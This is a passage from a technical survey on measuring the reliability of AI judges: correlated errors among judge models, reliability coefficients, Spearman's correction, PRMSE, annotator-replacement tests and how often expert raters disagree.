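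Errors correlate even more strongly when all the votes come from one model. Yang and colleagues formed each jury by sampling a single model several times and taking the majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of paired answers designed to mislead judges, the votes' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. To predict a jury's accuracy, they assumed that the chance of a correct vote varies from question to question according to a beta distribution, with more variation when the correlation is high.

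If each vote is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the errors correlate at 0.7, the majority is right only 80.5 per cent of the time. The model is then nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others, so the extra votes mostly repeat the first.

This correction reduced the median error in predicting the juries' accuracy on LLMBar from 0.078, when independence was assumed, to 0.008. That result across all the juries is stronger evidence than the example of the smallest Qwen3 model, whose juries of one, three and five scored 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482. The example is weaker because a larger jury of independent voters who are wrong more than half the time should do worse.

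Mixing models from different companies didn't make the errors independent either, at least when all the models had the same prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that neither the model family, the prompt style nor the training seed explained the shared errors. It also describes the danger of treating every judge's vote as separate evidence. In repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, a significance test that did this found a significant result 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a test that counted each pair once.

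The effective number of independent judges should come from correlations between their errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) instead uses correlations between their scores, which range from 0.49 to 0.71, and puts the limit at 1.4 to 2 judges. Scores also correlate because some answers are better than others, so this calculation makes the judges look more redundant than they are.

### Shared errors as signal

A generalizability study would not have revealed the errors that all of these judges share, because it has no correct answers to compare the scores with. A bias shared by every model becomes part of the universe score, just as a bias shared by a whole pool of raters becomes part of the true score. It therefore increases p, the component that counts as signal.

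Suppose real quality has a variance of 0.8, a bias common to all models adds 0.2, each model's own error has a variance of 0.2, and the three are unrelated. The study can't separate quality from the common bias, so it estimates p as 1.0.

| Number of models averaged | Reported generalizability | Share of variance due to real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0/1.2 = 0.83 | 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.0/1.02 = 0.98 | 0.8/1.02 = 0.78 |
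| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Each model's error, measured against real quality, has a variance of 0.4. Half of that variance is shared, so any two models' errors correlate at 0.5. Ten models are therefore equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent models. The panel still looks almost perfect by its generalizability coefficient, because the coefficient counts the shared error as signal. Kishore built a shared preference for long responses into the simulated scores, and the generalizability study counted that as signal too.

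Anand's results for SummEval fit this pattern. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised generalizability from 0.71 to 0.96. Kendall's tau between the judges' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and it stayed flat over the last four increases in design size. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the measures are on different scales, but the plateau in tau suggests that the later increases made the judges' ranking more reliable without bringing it closer to the experts' ranking.

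Agreement between models can even be a sign of less valid ratings. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were closer to each other than to those of trained observers, who had watched the lessons on video. Hardy and Kim then tried two kinds of panel. One kept only the lessons on which three models agreed, and the other gave more weight to models with better results on tests of teaching knowledge. Neither matched pupils' learning gains better than single models did, and both often matched them worse. Learning gains are a noisy measure of a single lesson, which would weaken any relationship with the ratings, but noise alone would not explain why the match was worse when models agreed.

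### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Some reliability statistics need only one judge, one prompt and one run. They are attractive because developers can calculate them without human labels, but because the judge never varies, its effects on the scores can't be separated from those of the answers.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. This old measure of *internal consistency* asks how far the items of a test rank people in the same way. For K items marked right or wrong, it is:

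KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)

An item's variance is the share of answers that satisfy it multiplied by the share that don't. If answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, the total scores vary more than they would if the items were unrelated, and the coefficient is high.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. The analysis covered the 180 answers for which the model returned usable verdicts, and 4.72 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Because a judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same KR-20, 0.52 should not be taken as the judge's reliability.

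We can calculate the figure without the judge. On average, the answers satisfied 5.51 of the ten points, so the item variances sum to about 2.47. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52.

The near-perfect match between the two coefficients was partly luck. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it again. Only 13 questions had usable answers, so the difference between the coefficients is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.07. The simulations are firmer evidence that KR-20 depends on the answers being judged. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72 per cent, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as Zhu made the answers more varied in quality.

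Any reliability coefficient of this form depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If a judge's errors have a variance of 1, its reliability is 0.8 for answers whose quality has a variance of 4, and 0.5 for answers whose quality has a variance of 1. If the required reliability were 0.7, the same judge would pass on the first set of answers and fail on the second.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a threshold of this kind. They had seven models score the same material with an original prompt and three slightly altered versions, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. From the four sets of scores, they estimated the underlying quality of each piece of work and calculated:

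marginal reliability = variance of the quality estimates / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

They consider values above 0.7 acceptable, and they take a low value to suggest that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects that the reliability ratio also depends on how much the samples vary in quality. Choi and colleagues vary the prompt, which gives them information about the judge that KR-20 can't provide, and they report sensitivity to the prompt as a separate figure. But varying the prompt doesn't remove the ratio's dependence on the samples.

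The results of Choi and colleagues support the objection. GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.92 for the relevance of news summaries but 0.48 for whether replies in a conversation were understandable. All seven models fell between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability, which they scored only as yes or no. If nearly all the replies were understandable, there was little variance for any judge to detect. Reliability also depended heavily on the scale. GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one.

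A low value is still a warning that a judge using this scale can't rank this material reliably, but it doesn't show that the model can't judge. A high value doesn't show that the model judges well either, because a preference that persists across all four versions of the prompt, such as one for a confident tone, is counted as part of the estimated quality. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the answers beside any reliability coefficient and, where correct verdicts exist, how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. In the science test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 per cent of those that were present, a clear leniency that KR-20 could not have detected.

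## What agreement with noisy human labels shows

When an AI judge disagrees with a human label, either the judge or the human could be wrong. Random errors in the labels lower even a perfect judge's measured agreement. A mediocre judge compared with careful raters could therefore get the same correlation, say 0.70, as an excellent judge compared with careless ones. In 1904 Charles Spearman published a correction that helps distinguish these cases. It also requires the correlation between two humans who scored the same work independently.

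### Correcting for human error

Let M be the judge's score and H the human's, with H = T + E as in the classical model. If the human's errors are unrelated to both the true score and the judge's score, the correction follows in four steps:

1. The errors add nothing to the covariance, so cov(M, H) = cov(M, T).
2. Dividing both sides by SD(M) × SD(H) gives cor(M, H) = cor(M, T) × SD(T)/SD(H).
3. Reliability is var(T)/var(H), so SD(T)/SD(H) is the square root of the reliability.
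4. Two humans whose errors are independent and equally large correlate at exactly the reliability, so their correlation can take its place.

The judge's correlation with the true score is therefore:

cor(M, T) = cor(M, H) / √cor(H₁, H₂)

Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.80, so even a judge that always gave the true score would correlate at only 0.80 with one of the experts. If a judge's observed correlation with an expert is 0.72, its correlation with the true score is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90.

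We can't interpret a judge's correlation with human scores without knowing how well human markers correlate with each other. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Opus 4.6 correlated at 0.56 with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, each of which had only one human score. The judge's correlation with the true score was 0.63 if two of those markers would have correlated at 0.80, but 0.90 if they would have correlated at only 0.39.

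The correction also depends on the errors being independent. If the second marker can see the first marker's score, the two will agree too well and the correction will be too small. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the human it is compared with, the correction will make it look better than it is.

### Agreeing with an expert more than another expert does

In the example, the judge agreed with an expert better (0.72) than a second expert did (0.64). Developers sometimes describe this as better than human performance, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds. Random errors by both experts lower the correlation between them, so a judge with less random error than an expert will agree with the first expert better than the second expert does. Here the judge only needs to correlate with the true score more strongly than a single expert does (0.80).

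Averaging two experts' scores has the same effect. The average has a reliability of 0.78, so it correlates with a third expert at √0.78 × 0.80, or 0.71. That is higher than the correlation of 0.64 between individual experts, even though the average contains no knowledge that the two experts lacked. An AI judge that had learned to imitate the typical expert, mistakes included, would gain in the same way.

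Developers often favour the judge even more by comparing it with the average of several human scores, while comparing the humans with each other one at a time. Suppose the judge and each expert have the same correlation with the true score, 0.80. The judge will correlate at 0.71 with the average of two experts and 0.78 with the average of ten, while the experts still correlate at 0.64 with each other. A fair comparison would hold out one expert and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the others.

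### The thresholds for automated scoring

Testing companies were scoring essays automatically long before they could use large language models. In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer proposed criteria for evaluating those systems. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report that three of them came into wide use:

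- The weighted kappa or correlation between the system and a human should be at least 0.70. At a correlation of 0.70, the two sets of scores share about half their variance (0.70² = 0.49), so this guards against scores that are more error than signal.
- *Degradation* should be below 0.10. This is the agreement between two humans minus the agreement between the system and a human. It guards against a system that reaches 0.70 but is still clearly worse than a second human.
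- The *standardised mean difference* should be below 0.15. This is the difference between the system's average and the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. It guards against a system that is too strict or too lenient overall.

The third criterion can detect a difference in average scores that the first misses. The judge in the ten-answer table had a weighted kappa of 0.80, but its average score was one point too low. Dividing that point by the expert's standard deviation of 1.41 gives a standardised difference of 0.71.

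The first two criteria depend on the quality of the human labels, in opposite directions. Spearman's correction gives the correlation with the true score that a judge needs to satisfy each of them:

| Correlation between two humans | Highest possible correlation with one human | Needed to reach 0.70 | Needed to keep degradation under 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | impossible | 0.47 |
| 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
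| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

With very noisy labels, a perfect judge fails the first criterion, while a judge that captures less than a quarter of the true variance (0.47² = 0.22) passes the second. Requiring a judge to meet both criteria prevents the weak judge from passing, but the perfect judge still fails.

### One scoring system, four groups of raters

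Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, measured how much label quality matters using simulated data, for which they knew the true scores. They generated true scores for 10,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 6, then added random errors to simulate 200 human raters. The raters were in four groups of 50, with average correlations between pairs of raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. They also simulated 25 automated scoring systems of varying accuracy.

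They then compared the scores of one of the better systems with the average of two raters from each group. The same system scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the noisiest group and 0.86 with the most consistent one. If the threshold were 0.70, the system would fail in a study that used the noisiest raters and pass easily in one that used the most consistent raters.

Degradation didn't solve the problem, since it ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. A negative value means that the system agreed with the humans better than they agreed with each other. Spearman's correction explains the range. Systems of this quality correlated at about 0.91 with the true scores. In the noisiest group, two raters correlated at 0.40 with each other, and their average has a reliability of 0.57. The system's expected correlation with that average is 0.91 × √0.57, or 0.69, so degradation is 0.40 − 0.69 = −0.29.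 For the most consistent group, the same calculation gives −0.06. The system therefore seems to outperform humans by the widest margin when the human labels are worst. Part of that margin arises because degradation compares the system with the average of two raters, but compares each rater with only one other.

Rankings of systems were also unreliable when each system had its own pair of raters. Some systems that were nearly perfect, as measured by degradation, ranked below some medium ones. Adding raters helped, but stable rankings required at least ten more ratings per response. When the same pair rated every system, the rankings were correct. Noisy labels are therefore a much smaller problem for a shared benchmark than for comparisons between studies.

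### From correlation to PRMSE

Spearman's correction removes the effect of random human error, but the result is still a correlation, so it ignores severity and spread. The *proportional reduction in mean squared error*, or PRMSE, takes both into account. It measures how much closer the judge's scores are to the true scores than we would get by giving every piece of work the average true score:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) / var(T)

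A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the constant, and a negative value means worse.

To see what lowers it, write ρ for the judge's correlation with the true score. The mean squared difference is the square of the difference in averages plus the variance of M − T, which is var(M) + var(T) − 2ρ × SD(M) × SD(T). We can rearrange that variance as:

(SD(M) − ρ × SD(T))² + (1 − ρ²) × var(T)

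Dividing everything by var(T) and subtracting from 1 gives:

PRMSE = ρ² − (difference in averages / SD(T))² − (SD(M)/SD(T) − ρ)²

The first penalty is for a judge that is too strict or too lenient. The second is for scores with the wrong spread, and it disappears when the judge's standard deviation is ρ times that of the true scores. An imperfect judge does best with scores slightly closer together than the true ones, because some of its extreme scores are errors.

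Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.9 with the true score and the ideal spread, but all its scores are too low by half a standard deviation of the true scores. Its PRMSE is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. Adding a constant to its scores would raise this to 0.81, the highest value that shifting or rescaling them can achieve.

Too much spread in a system's scores can lower PRMSE just as much. In the worst systems that Loukina and colleagues simulated, the random error had the same variance as the true scores. These systems' scores still correlated at 0.71 with the true scores, but their standard deviation was 1.41 times the true one, when the ideal was 0.71 times. Their PRMSE was therefore 0.50 − (1.41 − 0.71)², or about zero, which means they were no more accurate than giving every response the average score.

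### Estimating PRMSE

Nobody observes the true scores, but two independent human ratings of the same work are enough to estimate their variance. Suppose a single expert's scores have a variance of 1, two experts' scores differ by a mean square of 0.72, and the judge's scores differ from a single expert's by a mean square of 0.64. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each expert contributes half of the squared difference between them, so the error variance of one rating is 0.36.
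2. Subtracting that error from the variance of the human scores leaves a true variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Subtracting it from the judge's squared difference leaves 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.
3. PRMSE is 1 − 0.28/0.64, or 0.56.

Without the correction for human error, the same formula would have given 1 − 0.64/1, or 0.36. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the uncorrected figure for the same system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the quality of the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

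Only a random sample of the work needs two human ratings. The human errors must be random, with an average of zero, and unrelated to the work or its true score. Loukina and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many raters, so that no one person's habits affect all of it, and checking that the two sets of ratings have similar averages and variances. The assumptions about error fail if some essays are harder to mark consistently than others, and Loukina and colleagues leave open how well PRMSE would perform in that case.

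The number of doubly scored responses matters more than their share of the total. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With only 100 doubly scored responses and raters who correlated at 0.65, the estimates for one system spanned a range of 0.26. With the noisiest raters, some estimates were around 1.6, a value the true quantity cannot take. Many developers of AI judges have only a few hundred human labels, so their estimates could be too imprecise to be useful.

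### What counts as a good PRMSE

There is no agreed cut-off for PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one by working backwards from the consequences for pupils. They took a question from a school English test that asked pupils to describe a picture for up to two points, on which the automated scores were almost perfect. They then made those scores worse in different ways and recalculated the test results. In the shortest version of the test, where the question was worth 8.7 per cent of the points, they found:

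| Change to the automated scores | PRMSE | Pupils at the same level as with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 98.8% |
| Spread too wide | 0.678 | 98.7% |
| Average too high | 0.661 | 92.2% |
| Random noise | 0.603 | 95.8% |
| More random noise | 0.528 | 90.5% |

They suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum, unless other evidence supports the scores. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider what the test is for and how much of the total score comes from the automated system. But the table also shows that scores with nearly the same PRMSE can have different consequences. Scores with too wide a spread hardly affected the pupils' levels, probably in part because Casabianca and colleagues rounded the scores to whole points before using them. Scores that were too high changed far more results. A developer should therefore also report the correlation, the difference in averages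 and the spread separately.

PRMSE can be higher or lower than weighted kappa. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models score pupils' answers from Massachusetts state tests. For reading comprehension, Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.890 and a PRMSE of 0.941. For writing conventions, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.495 and a PRMSE of 0.231. Correcting for human error raises PRMSE, while errors in severity and spread lower it, sometimes more than they lower kappa.

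These particular values need caution, however. Tian and colleagues describe one official score per answer, which is not enough to separate human error from real differences between answers. They also use their own cut-offs, treating values above 0.75 as acceptable and values below 0.50 as inadequate.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

The thresholds and PRMSE measure how well a judge predicts human scores. A developer may have a more practical question: would it be just as good to use the judge as to hire another human annotator? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and often only 50 to 100 items:

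1. Leave out one annotator and treat the others as the standard.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the omitted annotator is closer to the others. With categories, closeness is the share of the others who chose the same label.
3. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the annotator, and how often the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
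5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most. This allowance can decide the result. Suppose three experts and a judge label 100 items. When each expert is compared with the judge, the expert is closer to the other two experts on 20 items, the judge is closer on 12, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, each expert scores 0.88 and the judge scores 0.80. The judge fails with ε at 0.1, but with ε at 0.2 it beats all three experts (t is about −2.1) and passes, even though each expert was closer more often than it was.

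Calderon and colleagues tried six models across ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but had difficulty with questions about shape, so a pass for a whole dataset doesn't show that a judge is adequate on every criterion.

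The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement before and after the replacement. The judge passes if the data show with enough confidence that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10 per cent. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, so the replacement may lower alpha by at most 0.04.

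Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 models and 20 datasets, although not every model could handle every type of data. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when the researchers counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, but some of that increase may come from giving each model several chances to pass.

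A judge that passes either test is about as good as a typical member of this group of annotators, so a pass means little if the group is poor. The newer test allows a larger drop in agreement when the humans already disagree a lot. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is still low agreement. A pass against tired or untrained annotators wouldn't justify replacing careful experts with the judge.

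The test did work well in one case where the correct answers were known. On a collection of small photographs, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and 8 of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the annotators were right 94 per cent of the time, so this is weaker evidence for tasks where annotators are often wrong.

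### How many raters a judge is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, proposed a measure of how good a judge is, which a pass or fail doesn't show. They called it *rater equivalence*, the number of human raters whose combined judgment would do as well as the judge. To calculate it, a developer sets aside one rater's labels as the standard and scores the judge against them. The developer then combines the labels of one or more of the other raters, scores each combination against the same standard, and averages the results over many choices of raters. The judge's rater equivalence is the number of raters at which the humans' score reaches the judge's.

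In the example where individual experts correlate with each other at 0.64, the average of two experts correlates with another expert at 0.71, and the average of three at 0.73. A judge with a correlation of 0.72 falls between the last two, so its rater equivalence is about 2.5 experts. This is more informative than saying that the judge beats a human. It also shows how easy a replacement test is, since a judge could pass one with a rater equivalence of about one.

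The result depends on how the developer combines the human labels. A poor method makes the panels less accurate, so it takes more humans to match the judge and the judge looks better. A high rater equivalence also has little value if the individual raters are bad.

Resnick and colleagues advise scoring a judge against one rater at a time and averaging the results, because a majority vote can hide disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of people would call any given comment in a set offensive, and a judge calls every comment offensive. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, with the majority of three people 65 per cent of the time, and with the majority of a very large panel almost always. If the other 40 per cent hold a legitimate view, agreement with the large panel greatly overstates how well the judge represents people's opinions.

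Spearman's correction and PRMSE both treat disagreement among raters as error. That makes sense if each comment has a correct classification that raters sometimes miss, but not if the classification is a matter of opinion. A developer can't tell which is the case from the ratings alone, and has to decide before choosing a statistic.

### The average rater as the target

All of these methods use the raters' collective judgment as the standard, so a mistake that every rater makes counts as part of the true score, just as it did in the generalizability studies. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on their test reproduces the annotators' majority vote, or their average when the labels are numbers. If the majority is wrong, a judge that gives the correct answer will do worse than one that repeats the mistake. Omar and colleagues say that a bias shared by the humans and the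 model limits every test that relies on human annotations.

In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) point out that when a scoring system learns to predict human ratings, the evidence for its scores depends on the evidence for those ratings. Developers therefore need a separate argument that the human raters were measuring the right thing.

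Resnick and colleagues show how uncertain a judge's accuracy can be when it is measured against noisy human labels. Suppose the labels are right 90 per cent of the time, and a judge matches them 90 per cent of the time. The judge might always be right, and disagree with the labels only where they are wrong. Or it might be right only 80 per cent of the time, because it repeats every wrong label and makes mistakes on another 10 per cent of the items.

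## How reliable expert labels are

A developer can find a minimum error rate for expert labels by having two experts label the same work and counting how often they differ. If every item has one correct label, at least one expert is wrong whenever they differ, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. It is higher than that if they sometimes make the same mistake.

### Physicians grading health answers

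HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the reply recommends emergency care. To check its AI judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the decisions of 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of them. One physician must be wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate must be at least about 11 per cent.

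The physicians agreed on the other 77.5 per cent, but they marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician almost as often as another physician does. The physicians' kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance, is only about 0.36.

HealthBench therefore uses *macro F1*, which gives the rarer label equal weight. The F1 for a label is twice the number of cases where both raters chose it, divided by the number of times the first rater chose it plus the number of times the second did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A perfect match scores 1, and the judge that marks everything as met scores about 0.44.

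Three other projects provide comparable figures. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a test of a newer judge on HealthBench's physician labels. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, grade the same replies to 250 Chinese medical cases, which produced 82,500 pairs of labels. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had two physicians grade a reply to each one before a panel settled their disagreements.

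| Labels | Ratings per item | Physicians with each other | AI judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as reported by Borgohain and Mariathas | usually 2 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| HealthBench, in *MeditronFO* | 2 to 5 | 0.672 | 0.698 (Gemma 4 31B) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2, one per group | 0.772 | 0.759 (GPT-5.1) |
| Hisada and colleagues | 2, then a panel | 0.756 | 0.851 (Qwen3.8 27B) |

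In the first three rows, the judge agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, but it may still be much stricter. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9 per cent of the Chinese criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0 and 54.3 per cent, so its scores would be 14 to 17 points lower than theirs. The 0.851 in the last row comes from a difference in labels. The judge's figure uses the panel's final labels, while the physicians' figure uses their original ones.

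How well physicians agree also depends on which model's replies they grade. In the Chinese study, macro F1 between the groups was 0.837 for replies by DeepSeek V3.2 but 0.715 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues found that low-agreement cases often involved plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Agreement on one model's replies may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on another's.

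### Professional work, exam questions and conference papers

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare slide decks, spreadsheets and other work by AI models with work by people in their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour, and three professionals graded each sample. A verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 if they called a tie. Agreement was 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. It averaged 70.8 per cent between professionals and 65.7 per cent between a professional and the AI judge. Random verdicts would average 50 per cent agreement without ties, or 56 per cent if wins, losses and ties were equally common.

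In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators graded the same ten assignments on open-ended business cases. Their scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 14 of 30 pairs (46.7 per cent). The AI judge's score was that close to an annotator's in 40 per cent of comparisons, but with only ten assignments, this is weak evidence that the judge agrees less with humans than they do with each other.

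Experts agree far more often when the criteria are factual. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, uses checks such as whether a calculated value is within a stated tolerance. Three human raters agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with them 96.2 per cent of the time. The judge therefore disagreed with a human 3.8 per cent of the time, 19 times the 0.2 per cent rate between humans. The paper describes the judge's result as matching 96.4 per cent of human agreement.

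Specialists often dispute the answers to hard exam questions, even though these too seem to have objective answers. For GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions by David Rein and colleagues, two specialists in the relevant field attempted each question. They chose the official answer 65 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Humanity's Last Exam, published by Long Phan and colleagues in 2025, estimated that experts disagreed with about 15 per cent of its public answers, and about 18 per cent in a later check of biology, chemistry and health questions. An AI judge on an exam like this usually only compares an answer with the official one, so it may do that perfectly and still mark a correct answer wrong when the official one is mistaken.

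Two large experiments in peer review have measured how well experts agree about research. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, programme chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed on 74 per cent of the papers (kappa 0.33), but someone who rejected every paper would have agreed with either committee about as often.

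NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them. They would have disagreed on about 35 per cent if they had accepted the same share of papers at random, so the kappa is about 0.34. These are decisions by whole committees, so an AI reviewer that matched one committee's decisions only moderately well might agree with it as well as a second committee would.

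### What thirty items can establish

Many validation studies have far fewer labels. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon their positions when users challenge them with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o judged whether each model had held its position or at least partly given way. Human annotators labelled 152 items, but only 30 of these had labels from two people.

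On those 30 items, the two people agreed 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.395. The judge's kappa with the humans was 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that the main source of error is ambiguity near the boundary between labels, rather than a systematic failure of the judge.

A rough confidence interval shows how little 30 items can establish. The standard error of kappa is approximately:

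√(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ)

With pₒ at 0.70 and n at 30, a kappa of 0.395 implies that 1 − pₑ is 0.30/0.605, or about 0.496. The standard error is therefore 0.084/0.496 = 0.17. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.73, so the two people's agreement might be anywhere from barely better than chance to good.

If the experts had agreed on one more item, their kappa would have been 0.46, so the whole gap between them and the judge amounts to about one item. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take roughly 330 items with two human labels each.

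A larger sample would still not rule out systematic errors. If the judge's only mistake were wrongly labeling models as having given way, the reported rate would be too high, but the judge's kappa could still be at least as high as the humans'.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are slips, as when an expert misreads an answer or overlooks an error. Slips show up when experts repeat a task and disagree with themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on difficult comparisons, human verdicts were inconsistent for 33 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. That figure includes changes between a preference and a tie, not only complete reversals. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent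 of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the rate of slips there is unknown.

Differences in severity seem to be a small part of the disagreement in HealthBench. They accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance in the labels, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marked criteria as met about 7 percentage points more often. Some pairs of raters can differ much more. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites an evaluation programme in which two reviewers scoring the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

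Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 15.8 per cent of the variance to the criteria and the remaining 81.8 per cent to individual cases, and they interpret that remainder largely as noise. But their model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies on which the physicians agreed. We can estimate disagreement directly from pairs of physicians, who disagreed on about 22 per cent of cases. That implies a variance within cases of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60 per cent of the variance, and severity accounts for only about 4 per cent of that disagreement.

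Vague criteria leave experts to choose their own standard. Physicians disagreed somewhat more on criteria with evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in disagreement. This figure may understate the effect of vague wording, because there were only 34 criteria and most were evaluative. Near-perfect agreement on the factual checks in *MKA* suggests that precise criteria can improve agreement a lot, although those tasks also differ in other ways.

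Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately classified some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4 per cent when only the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2 per cent when there was no uncertainty. Even so, these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

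The 13.4 per cent does not mean that physicians rarely have real differences of view. Two physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a reply should say so. They can also agree on the evidence but differ over how much risk a patient should take, or how much detail a worried patient needs. To isolate such differences, a developer would need to give the experts full information and a clear criterion, adjust for how harshly each expert grades, and check that each gives the same verdict again later. Any disagreement that remains is probably a difference of view.

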